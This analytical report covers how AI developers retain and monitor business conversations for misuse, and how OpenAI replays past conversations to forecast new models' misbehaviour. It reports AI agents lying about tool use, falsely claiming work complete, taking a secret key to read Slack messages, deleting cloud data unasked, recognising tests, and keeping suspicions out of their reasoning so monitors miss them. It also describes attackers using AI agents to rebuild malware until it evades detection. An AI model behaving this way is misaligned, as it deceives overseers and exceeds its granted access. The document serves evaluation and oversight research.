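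Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so an assessor needs to know which of them a customer has chosen, as well as whether the customer uses EFS. The table below assumes all three, and its column for the 30-day rule describes Anthropic's own API.

| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer |
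| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer, as previewed | The customer |
| Who or what reads it | Anthropic's software, then approved staff if it flags something | OpenAI's software | Anthropic's software |
| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer |
| How to settle a disputed alert | Anthropic can reread the text | The customer can show OpenAI the text | The customer's staff confirm or dismiss it |

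Anthropic was still rolling out EFS to customers in phases at the end of 2026. In early December its developer documentation listed EFS alongside the older arrangements, but the request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, did not guarantee access. Customers who use EFS also lose some features. For example, the API rejects new batches, and Anthropic's hosted agents do not run.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule remains the default for covered models, although CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* described the September announcement as a reversal. Anthropic did make a large temporary exception. Until EFS is ready for them, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. AWS offered this for Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock until 31 December 2026.

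During this transition, neither the old safeguard nor its replacement covers these customers. Anthropic wrote in August that retention was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks", and within weeks it let some customers use the same models without it. Real-time classifiers still run on their requests. These customers are probably less likely than most to attack anyone, since they include large banks and use the models internally. But an insider or someone with a stolen key could spread an attack over many harmless-looking requests. Anthropic may withdraw the exception in response to misuse, but it is less likely to notice misuse without stored conversations.

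A similar exception applies to some security specialists. Anthropic requires data retention in its programme for approved cybersecurity work so that it can monitor for misuse, but it allows members with an exemption for Fable or Mythos to use zero data retention. An inventory of routes should list these organisations separately, because they have permission for riskier work and no record of it is stored.

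### Whether the software can read what the company cannot

Both customer-controlled schemes depend on a distinction between a company's staff and its software. The software has to decrypt the text to look for patterns, wherever the text is stored. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that a promise that employees cannot see the data does not cover the company's systems. When the schemes were announced, neither company had published its criteria for judging something unsafe or an independent audit of its design.

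Secure hardware, which Google has worked on for usage data, could let customers check which program had read their text. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such technology gives stronger guarantees than policy alone, but lists appeals and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates are difficult because the customer has approved one program and the developer now wants to run another on the same text. If the customer can inspect the new program closely, both the customer and a dishonest employee can learn what the monitoring looks for. Otherwise, the customer has to trust the developer again.

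### What the developer can learn from the alerts

Gogia described the disagreement in August as one about where the evidence is kept. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI in one respect towards leaving evidence with the customer. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, whereas Anthropic's announcement describes flags going directly to the customer and does not mention a copy for Anthropic. Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply, so it may receive some signal, and an assessor should ask what it receives.

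How much a developer can see of flagged sessions affects how well it can estimate misuse of its model. Suppose that business customers have 10 million sessions in three months, 20 of which are part of real attacks. The monitoring software catches 15 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the rest, which adds 100 false alarms. A developer that had the text could read all 115 flagged sessions and find the 15 attacks. If it had only categories and severities, it would know that the software had raised 115 alerts about cyber attacks, but not whether 15 or 100 of them were real. A developer that received nothing could not tell whether there had been few attacks or the software had stopped working.

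Customers could supply much of the missing information without revealing any conversation. Each might report how many sessions the monitoring software scanned, how many it flagged, and how many flags the customer's staff confirmed. The developer could then compare false-alarm rates between customers and notice when monitoring had stopped. The number of confirmed flags would be the least reliable figure, because a company that finds an employee attacking someone else's network has legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an overworked security team may dismiss alerts too quickly.

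Counting alerts would not reveal the five attacks that the software missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would hardly help, because attacks are so rare. A better test is for a customer to let the developer run a practice attack through its account, spread over several sessions, and see whether an alert arrives. This checks the monitoring directly without exposing any real client's text. The test would have to be repeated after updates, and with attack methods that the software's designers did not choose.

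If customers store their conversations themselves, a developer that discovers a new kind of attack can in principle update its software and rescan the stored text wherever it is kept. Under ordinary zero data retention, there is nothing left to scan. But when each customer's text sits in a separate account, it is harder to recognize that the same attacker used one customer's stolen key to find a weakness and another's to exploit it. To do so, the developer would have to combine some information across customers, such as scores or technical traces, and each customer would have to agree.

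Who should receive an alert depends largely on who is likely to be misusing the account. If a thief has taken a bank's API key, the bank is the victim and has good reason to act, so it is sensible to tell the bank first. If a criminal group opened the account itself, an alert to the customer would go to the criminals. Anthropic offers EFS only to organisations it considers eligible, which makes criminal customers less likely. For a small, unfamiliar API customer, review by the developer would be hard to replace.

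A wrapper falls between these cases. Suppose the lawyer with the hacker's code is using the legal-research product when the software flags her. The wrapper company holds the account, but it has no right to judge a law firm's privileged work, and the firm may not want it to know about the case. Anthropic says it is working to support third-party products. To be useful here, the software would have to send the flag to the law firm without showing the text to the wrapper company.

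### What Anthropic found in conversations it could read

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows some of what an investigator can do with the content of conversations. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyber attacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

In one case, a suspected Russian state operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine and its allies. The attackers had AI agents check whether security products detected their malware and, if so, rebuild it until they no longer did. The group also broke into hotel Wi-Fi suppliers to reach particular guests. Anthropic could describe the methods, the targets and much of the stolen material. An alert reading "cyber, severe" would have been enough to justify closing the account, but not to describe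 the operation or identify which organisations to warn.

Another set of cases involved people Anthropic suspects of belonging to the criminal collective ShinyHunters. They stole AI API keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A 30-day window would have covered all of that period. But one attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. A flag that waited overnight for the customer's security team or a reviewer at Anthropic would have come too late. Unless the software can block the account automatically, stored conversations help mainly with investigating such fast attacks afterwards.

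These cases give only limited support to the 30-day rule. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, all the misuse in the report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule does not cover. Anthropic evidently reconstructed long operations without the rule, presumably from consumer conversations and from business sessions that its systems had flagged. Defenders of the rule can plausibly answer that more capable models will attract attackers who are better at avoiding flags, but the published cases do not test this.

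The near absence of Fable and Mythos from the report is also not good evidence that nobody misused them. Fable was available for only about two of the nine months. Attackers may have preferred models with looser cyber safeguards, the safeguards may have worked, or the monitoring may have missed something. Anthropic also says that it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Readers therefore cannot estimate a rate of misuse from the report, which also leaves out any operations that no one noticed.

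Even complete conversations do not always reveal a person's purpose. One of the attackers claimed to have collected bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to people who report security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had broken into and extorted. A reviewer who read only the sessions about the bounties would have seen lawful research. The same difficulty arose in biology with the few ambiguous contractor transcripts. Anthropic's staff had the full text of those, but they needed to know who the person was, where they worked and what they did next.

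### The case against keeping conversations

The strictest objections come from professions with duties of secrecy. Lutkus warned lawyers, doctors and financial firms to consider the 30-day rule before processing another sensitive document. A law firm still has a duty to its client even if few people at Anthropic can open the file. The customers who helped design EFS told Anthropic that any human reviewer of privileged legal material or drug-safety reports had to be one of their own staff, who already had the training and clearance. EFS meets this objection fairly well, but the 30-day rule does not, because a false alarm about the associate's client could expose the text to a stranger and keep it on file for up to two years.

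Data-protection law is a more practical obstacle. The Next Web notes that the EU's data-protection regulation (GDPR) and rules for health and financial records make it awkward for European customers to approve storage by the provider. Customers also told Anthropic that if they let another company hold their data, they have to notify all their own customers and update contracts. But the law does not rule out every form of storage. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offer arrangements for US health data under which they may keep patients' information with extra protections. So for many firms the difficulty is the work and delay involved in getting approval, and storing the data in a cloud account they already use avoids much of it.

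Stored text can also be stolen. If prompts are kept for 30 days, a firm that sends 1,000 a day has about 30,000 in storage at any time. Anthropic's threat report describes an attacker who broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Storing each customer's text separately would keep a single break-in at the developer from exposing everyone. But it would not make each store safer, and a small company may protect its cloud account less well than Anthropic protects its servers.

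Some critics worry more about government demands for data than about theft. Securosis, a security research firm, questioned whether Anthropic could resist pressure from the US Department of Defense to hand over customers' data. Encrypting the data with the customer's own keys offers some protection against such pressure, provided that the developer's software cannot be made to copy the text while reading it. Securosis also criticised AWS for introducing the June storage requirement without warning, because compliance teams need time to assess such a change.

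A court order can override a company's promise to delete data. In 2025, in the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased themselves. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because it had never kept their data. A 30-day retention limit does not give the same protection, because a court can order a company to preserve the data it still holds before the 30 days are up.

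When a customer such as a bank stores the logs, someone suing Anthropic might try to obtain them from the bank instead of from Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had addressed that possibility when they announced their schemes. The bank also takes on a new legal risk, because its own opponents in court may demand a month of employees' prompts that would not otherwise have been kept. Gogia said that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation instead of removing it, and the same seems to be true of this legal risk.

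## Forecasting a new model's behaviour from visible traffic

A developer can also use the conversations it is allowed to keep to test a new model on real requests before release. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for this called deployment simulation, which runs an unreleased model on past conversations and counts how often it misbehaves. OpenAI later compared some of its forecasts with what happened, so the study is unusually good evidence of how far a developer can predict a model's behaviour from the use it can see.

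### How the replay works

Suppose the associate pastes her break clause into a personal ChatGPT account while GPT-5.2 is the current model and OpenAI is preparing to release GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues draw a random sample of past messages, and software removes account details and identifying information. For each message, they keep the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and delete GPT-5.2's reply and everything after it. GPT-5.4 then writes a new reply.

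An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list, and they add any that are important. For each kind, they write fixed instructions for a grader, another model that decides whether a reply shows that misbehaviour. One kind is lying about tools, such as claiming to have searched for case law without doing so. If the grader finds this in 20 of 100,000 replies, the researchers forecast a rate of 20 per 100,000. After the release, the same grader checks real replies from GPT-5.4, and the researchers compare the actual rate with the forecast.

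This comparison does not test the grader. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools, both rates fall by half and the forecast looks just as accurate. The method also generates only one reply per conversation. If GPT-5.4 tended to make people depend on it over many exchanges, a conversation whose earlier replies came from GPT-5.2 might not reveal this. In preliminary experiments, simulating several exchanges did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

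### How well the forecasts predicted changes

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered the "Thinking" versions of four models in the GPT-5 series, which reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the rest are forms of deception.

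Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. For the earlier models, the researchers applied the method when they could already know the real rates. They registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the software and registered the main forecasts on 20 April, after the release, but did not look at the real rates until the next day.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's existing tests, built from difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumes that each fault will be as common in the new model as in the old one.

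When the real rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. These cases cover only harmful content, because the difficult prompts do not test for deception. Nine of the 13 come from the retrospective studies. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of such large changes.

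The simulation's lead over the difficult prompts comes from five cases. Three of them concern extremism, where the difficult prompts produced no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Extremism was also so rare that, at GPT-5.1's real rate of 2 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain about four examples. In the 14 cases where a rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times. In the 13 cases with large changes, the simulation was right 12 times. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported this as "92 percent of the time", which sounds much firmer than 12 out of 13. The simulation does seem better at spotting large changes, but 13 cases are too few to establish how much better.

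### How well the forecasts predicted rates

A developer also wants to know how common each fault will be. OpenAI reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a fault that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Reusing the previous model's rates would probably give a high correlation too, because some faults are hundreds of times as common as others and mostly stay that way.

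The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
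| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast the rate of lying about tools to within 5 per cent, even though the real rate more than tripled. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had run a search. This happened 21 times as often as forecast. A developer that trusted the simulation would have thought calculator hacking had nearly disappeared when it had tripled.

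Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming unchanged rates. The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader finds *K* faults in *N* replies, the loss is

*L* = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower loss is better, and the loss is highest when a forecast predicts a low rate for a kind of misbehaviour that turns out to be common. The simulation had a lower loss for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average loss was slightly higher. Its better result on lying about tools almost exactly offset its worse result on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference.

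Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many respects, which made the assumption of no change hard to beat. For the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation was closer to the new model's actual rate than the old rate was in eight. For the other nine, it was closer in only three. This is a reasonable defence, because large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before a release which kinds will change. OpenAI acknowledges that occasional large errors make it hard to know whether a predicted rise is real or comes from the simulation.

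The simulation made better forecasts than the difficult prompts did, though mistakes in the analysis weaken this result. At first, its forecasts had a lower loss for eight of the nine kinds of harmful content that both methods covered. After seeing the real rates, the researchers found an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse, and correcting it reduced the eight to six. They also found that they had entered the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had favoured the simulation over the assumption of no change. They report both errors and warn against treating the corrected comparison with difficult prompts as confirmation, even though it was still just statistically significant at the usual threshold.

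The evidence that the method finds new faults is even weaker. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it in a simulation of that release. But it was fairly common, and it is the only new form of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT during the period. The audit found nothing new in the real GPT-5.4 conversations, so the researchers conclude that no new fault occurred more than about 3 times per 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit notices anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, and one successful detection is little support for that assumption.

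### Unrealistic replay and changes in use

A forecast of the overall failure rate can be wrong because it misjudges how often the model fails on each kind of request, *f*ᵢ, or because the share of each kind, *w*ᵢ, has changed. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference between the replayed and real failure rates had to come from the replay. They then compared that replay with one based on GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the effect of changes in the conversations.

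Unrealistic replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software differed from what ChatGPT uses to generate replies, which they have since fixed. Tool results are harder to reproduce, because a web search repeated weeks later may return different pages.

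This is encouraging, since OpenAI can improve its software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. However, the error from changed use was small for a release that did not greatly change what people could do with ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would work if a model's abilities suddenly expanded. For example, if a new model can file documents with a court for the first time, no past conversation will contain a user asking it to correct a filing it has just made.

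Newer conversations would probably improve the forecast. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the sample ended on 31 January 2026, while the real GPT-5.4 rates cover 12 to 26 March. The rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's standing instructions, so the figures do not measure changes in use alone.

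Improvements to the pipeline have also made older forecasts harder to check. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said it could not fairly compare its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates because the pipeline had changed too much. When it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with the newer pipeline, the median error was still a factor of 1.5. OpenAI could avoid this problem by keeping a working copy of each old pipeline until it has scored the forecasts made with it.

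The same system card predicts changes by comparing simulations of the new and old models, which removes some of the errors the simulations share. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, would misrepresent its work as complete about 30 per cent less often than GPT-5.5. But OpenAI counted a change as significant if there was less than a one in ten chance of seeing it by luck, and did not adjust for testing many faults at once. If ten faults were tested this way and none had really changed, about one would still appear to have changed, on average.

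### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, in which case the test underestimates how often it will misbehave in use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for this recognition. Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's behaviour to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The copy labelled 5.38 per cent of real conversations as evaluations, 5.12 per cent of simulated ones, and between 98.9 and 100 per cent of those from traditional evaluations. The traditional evaluations included mathematics problems, programming tasks and scenarios designed to reveal scheming.

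The detector seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

The researchers also examined GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The model wrote that it was in an alignment test 0.018 per cent of the time in real conversations, 0.007 per cent in simulation, and between 1.2 and 26.8 per cent in traditional alignment tests.

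These results show that replayed conversations look much more like real use than the traditional tests do. They are weaker evidence that a model cannot recognise a replay, because a detector that labelled 5 per cent of everything at random would give the same result for real and simulated conversations. A more informative test would be to show the detector a real reply and a replayed one to the same message and ask which is real, as OpenAI did for its coding agent. The awareness test also replayed GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.2. In a forecast, the new model reads replies that an older model wrote, and might detect that they are not its own.

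### What the ChatGPT sample leaves out

The main forecasts cover less use than the term "ChatGPT traffic" suggests. OpenAI left out people who do not share their data, temporary chats, its own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, and the coding agent Codex. It also left out conversations with attached files, because its software could not process them.

Even a question from the associate's personal account would be missing if she uploaded the lease as a file or used a temporary chat. Much of the professional work where a wrong answer would do the most harm is therefore probably missing.

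A fault found in one route is fairly good evidence that the model has the same fault in others. GPT-5.4 sometimes lies about its tools in ChatGPT, so a company that builds a legal-research product on it should test for that fault. But if the audit finds no new faults in chats without files, this is little evidence of how the model handles a folder of contracts.

Predictions about whether a fault will become more common probably also apply to users of the same app who do not share their data, since they get the same model with much the same instructions and tools. But these users may ask about more sensitive subjects, so the rate of harmful replies about self-harm, for example, could differ.

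Developers should not apply the rates themselves to the API or to other firms' products. How often a model lies about its tools depends on how often it uses them, and the legal-research product may search for cases on every question. The product's standing instructions could make such lies rarer by requiring a link to every case, or more common by discouraging the model from admitting that it found nothing. Safeguards may also differ between routes to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecasts rates of harmful content for the model alone, so OpenAI expects lower rates in a product with additional safeguards.

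The figure of about 5 per cent for evaluation awareness also comes from ChatGPT traffic. Many companies use the API to run their own automated tests, so a detector would probably label more of the API traffic as evaluations, often correctly.

The replay method might work on API traffic, but OpenAI would need customers' permission and a way to reproduce each customer's tools.

### Replaying a coding agent's work

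Coding agents are hard to replay because many of their commands depend on files or services that have since changed. OpenAI also cannot let an unreleased model run those commands on live systems, because the model might cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues studied this problem using about 120,000 Codex jobs run by OpenAI's own employees. They chose only jobs for which they had a full copy of the code.

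Another model, GPT-5.4, imitated the tools by producing a plausible result for each command the agent issued. It could consult the record of the original job, run commands on a copy of the code from that time, look up past commands and their results, and read from network services without changing anything. The original record also let it reproduce ordinary problems such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead an agent to misbehave.

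A judge model then compared the real and replayed versions of each job and tried to pick the real one. It picked the replay 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information, and 49.5 per cent of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers had used agents to refine the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the same simulator might do less well against a new judge. Replaying GPT-5.4's jobs with GPT-5.4 also gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones.

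OpenAI has used the method for several releases since. Its simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found increases of a similar size when it monitored employees' actual use. This supports the method, although some of the replayed jobs came from employees who were already using an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol. By then the replay fooled the judge 42 per cent of the time.

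For the next major model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal jobs. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one of the 34, an employee had asked why some notifications arrived twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be due to chance, but it may overstate Astra's improvement. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of the replayed jobs, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. That is much less reassuring than the result for GPT-5.2. OpenAI replies that the 0.76 per cent figure is not directly comparable, because several models produced the original traffic, and that the replay still fooled the judge 42.6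 per cent of the time. When OpenAI removed the jobs in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags.

However, this correction removes only jobs in which a model wrote down its suspicion. According to the same system card, Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulation by judging the chain of thought, so Astra may have misbehaved in ways that the monitor missed. The monitor is less likely to have missed conspicuous actions such as deleting data, which OpenAI says a monitor can usually recognise from the commands alone, so at least part of the fall in serious flags is probably real.

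Tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, show the same difficulty outside the simulation. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 per cent of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it could reason. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

OpenAI cautions that these simulations do not directly measure safety outside the company. Its employees have unusual access to code and infrastructure, and often run the model at its highest reasoning settings. An outside customer may give an agent vaguer instructions and supervise it less closely. The experiments show that a developer can replay an agent's work realistically when it has the code and the tool records, but it usually has neither for a customer's agent on the API.

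### Forecasting from public conversations

Outside evaluators cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use WildChat conversations instead. WildChat's creators collected a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the fault rates in those replies with the actual rates in ChatGPT.

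Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. That is surprisingly good for conversations about two years old. The WildChat forecasts were less helpful for comparing models. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

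Sheahan and Carroll, who had also worked on the main study, extended the test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95 per cent fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. But for six faults related to agents' work, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few very large errors may explain much of that figure. Even so, an evaluator should not use WildChat to estimate how often an agent will misreport its work.

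The contents of WildChat help to explain this weakness. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting, and few resembled long tasks that involve tools. Yet when GPT-5.1 replied to them, its rate of calculator hacking was similar to its rate in real use, even though the conversations long predated the model. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new model's faults if they contain the kinds of request that trigger those faults.

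Outside evaluators face a further obstacle because developers generally do not show them the raw chain of thought. Without it, the average error for the deceptive and related faults rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error rose more for some faults, roughly tripling for concealed uncertainty, because a grader that reads only a confident answer cannot tell that the model was uncertain.

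Researchers can also use WildChat to test models from different companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models by four developers and used GPT-5.4 to judge how often each model's replies were misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes test conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

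Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also affects behaviour when the stakes are high, or both methods may mostly measure common failings such as inventing facts and misjudging when to refuse. The second seems more likely, because few WildChat users gave a model a chance to deceive its overseers or protect itself from shutdown. The OpenAI judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

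### What evaluators without private logs can do

For ordinary chat, an outside evaluator can use WildChat to roughly estimate which faults are common and which are rare, with each rate uncertain by a factor of three or more. For agents, the evaluator needs different data. The evaluator could write a grader and ask the developer to run it on a private replay and report only the counts. The evaluator would not have to read anyone's conversations, but would depend on the developer to draw the sample and run the test honestly.

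Companies that build products on a model can help forecast its behaviour on the routes the developer cannot see. The firm behind the legal-research product may have the lawyers' questions, the retrieved cases and the record of each search. If its contracts allow, it could replay those with a new model before switching to it, and give an evaluator the fault rates without sharing the text.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar approach at the bank Nubank, which tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. A batch of 100 takes under ten minutes, and the tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Most of the engineering work went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems. Tools that would change a customer's records returned invented responses. The paper presents the simulation as an aid to development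 decisions rather than a perfect copy of real use, and Nubank still relies on live results to decide what to deploy. Nubank's work shows that a company other than the model's developer can run such tests, but it does not test whether OpenAI's forecasts are accurate.

No other developer appears to have published a replication of OpenAI's study. A replication using WildChat would be especially useful, because WildChat's conversations come from people using OpenAI's older models and may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's newer models better than that of Claude or Gemini. Anthropic and Google could test this by replaying WildChat with their own models and comparing the resulting rates with those in their consumer apps. They would need to publish only the two sets of rates, not any private conversations.

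## Calculating how much the hidden traffic could change the answer

A forecast from visible traffic covers only the use that a developer can sample. OpenAI's main forecasts excluded the API and ChatGPT Enterprise. To estimate how often a model fails across all its use, an assessor has to assume something about the rest. A short formula shows how much the estimate depends on that assumption.

Let *h* be the hidden share of conversations, *v* the rate at which the model fails in visible conversations, and *u* the rate at which it fails in hidden ones. The overall failure rate is

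*p* = (1 − *h*)*v* + *hu*

This is the earlier formula for the overall failure rate, with all use divided into two kinds. The developer can measure *v* and may be able to estimate *h*, but it has no direct measurement of *u*.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose a developer checks a random sample of 100,000 visible conversations for one serious fault, recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine, and finds no cases. The true rate may still be above zero. If the model fails at rate *v*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *v*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

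*v*ₘₐₓ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a guide to small medical trials, gives the exact version. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the approximation 3/*n* to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For 100,000 conversations, the limit is 3 per 100,000, or 0.003 per cent.

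The limit depends on the quality of the sample and the grader. If the grader misses half of all dangerous doses, the limit doubles to 0.006 per cent. If the 100,000 conversations come from 5,000 people who each ask much the same thing 20 times, the sample may provide little more information than 5,000 independent conversations, which would give a limit of 0.06 per cent.

### The widest possible bounds

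An assessor who assumes nothing about hidden traffic has to let *u* take any value from 0 (the model never fails there) to 1 (it always fails). The overall rate then lies between these bounds:

(1 − *h*)*v* ≤ *p* ≤ (1 − *h*)*v* + *h*

The upper and lower bounds on the overall rate differ by exactly *h*, the share of conversations that are hidden. If *h* is 30 per cent and *v*, the rate in visible conversations, is at most 0.003 per cent, the overall rate could be anything from zero to about 30 per cent.

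In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, the economist Charles Manski (1988) derived these bounds for surveys that lose track of some participants. In one such survey, researchers interviewed 106 homeless men in Minneapolis and looked for them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21 had a home. The share with a home was therefore between 20 per cent (21 of 106), if none of the 42 missing men had one, and 59 per cent (63 of 106), if all of them did. Economists call this approach partial identification because the data narrow the answer to a range.

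Checking more visible conversations barely narrows the range. If the developer checked a million and again found no failures, the upper limit would move only from 30.002 to 30.0002 per cent. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, explains that a larger sample reduces random error, but the uncertainty from missing data remains until researchers collect a different kind of data or reduce the amount missing.

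Worst-case bounds can include rates that nobody believes, such as a model recommending dangerous doses in 30 per cent of all conversations. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran used such bounds for surveys with missing answers in 1953, then abandoned them because the results were often so conservative. But narrowing the bounds requires an assumption about the hidden traffic, and an assessor who starts with the widest bounds has to state that assumption openly. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off that Manski (2003) calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*.

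A modest assumption can greatly narrow the range of possible answers if there is good reason for it. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, studied infections in April 2020, when Illinois had tested only about 0.5 per cent of its population, so the test results alone revealed almost nothing about the overall infection rate. They assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, since tests went mainly to those with symptoms or a known contact. This lowered the upper limit on the Illinois infection rate to 51.7 per cent. The limit remained so high largely because they allowed for up to 40 per cent of people with negative results to be infected. Graders that miss failures would likewise keep the upper limit on a model's failure rate high.

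### How much worse hidden traffic would have to be

For AI models, there is no equally good reason to assume that hidden traffic is safer than visible traffic. An assessor can instead limit how much worse it is. If the failure rate in hidden traffic is at most *k* times the visible limit, then

*p* ≤ *v*ₘₐₓ(1 − *h* + *hk*)

With 30 per cent of traffic hidden and *k* = 10, the overall limit is 0.003 per cent × (0.7 + 3), or about 0.011 per cent. That is slightly too high for an assessor who can tolerate at most 0.01 per cent.

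The assessor can also work backwards from the tolerance *t* to find the largest acceptable value of *k*:

*k* = (*t*/*v*ₘₐₓ − (1 − *h*))/*h*

In the example, this means the assessment holds only if hidden traffic is less than about 8.8 times worse. The table gives this limit for other hidden shares.

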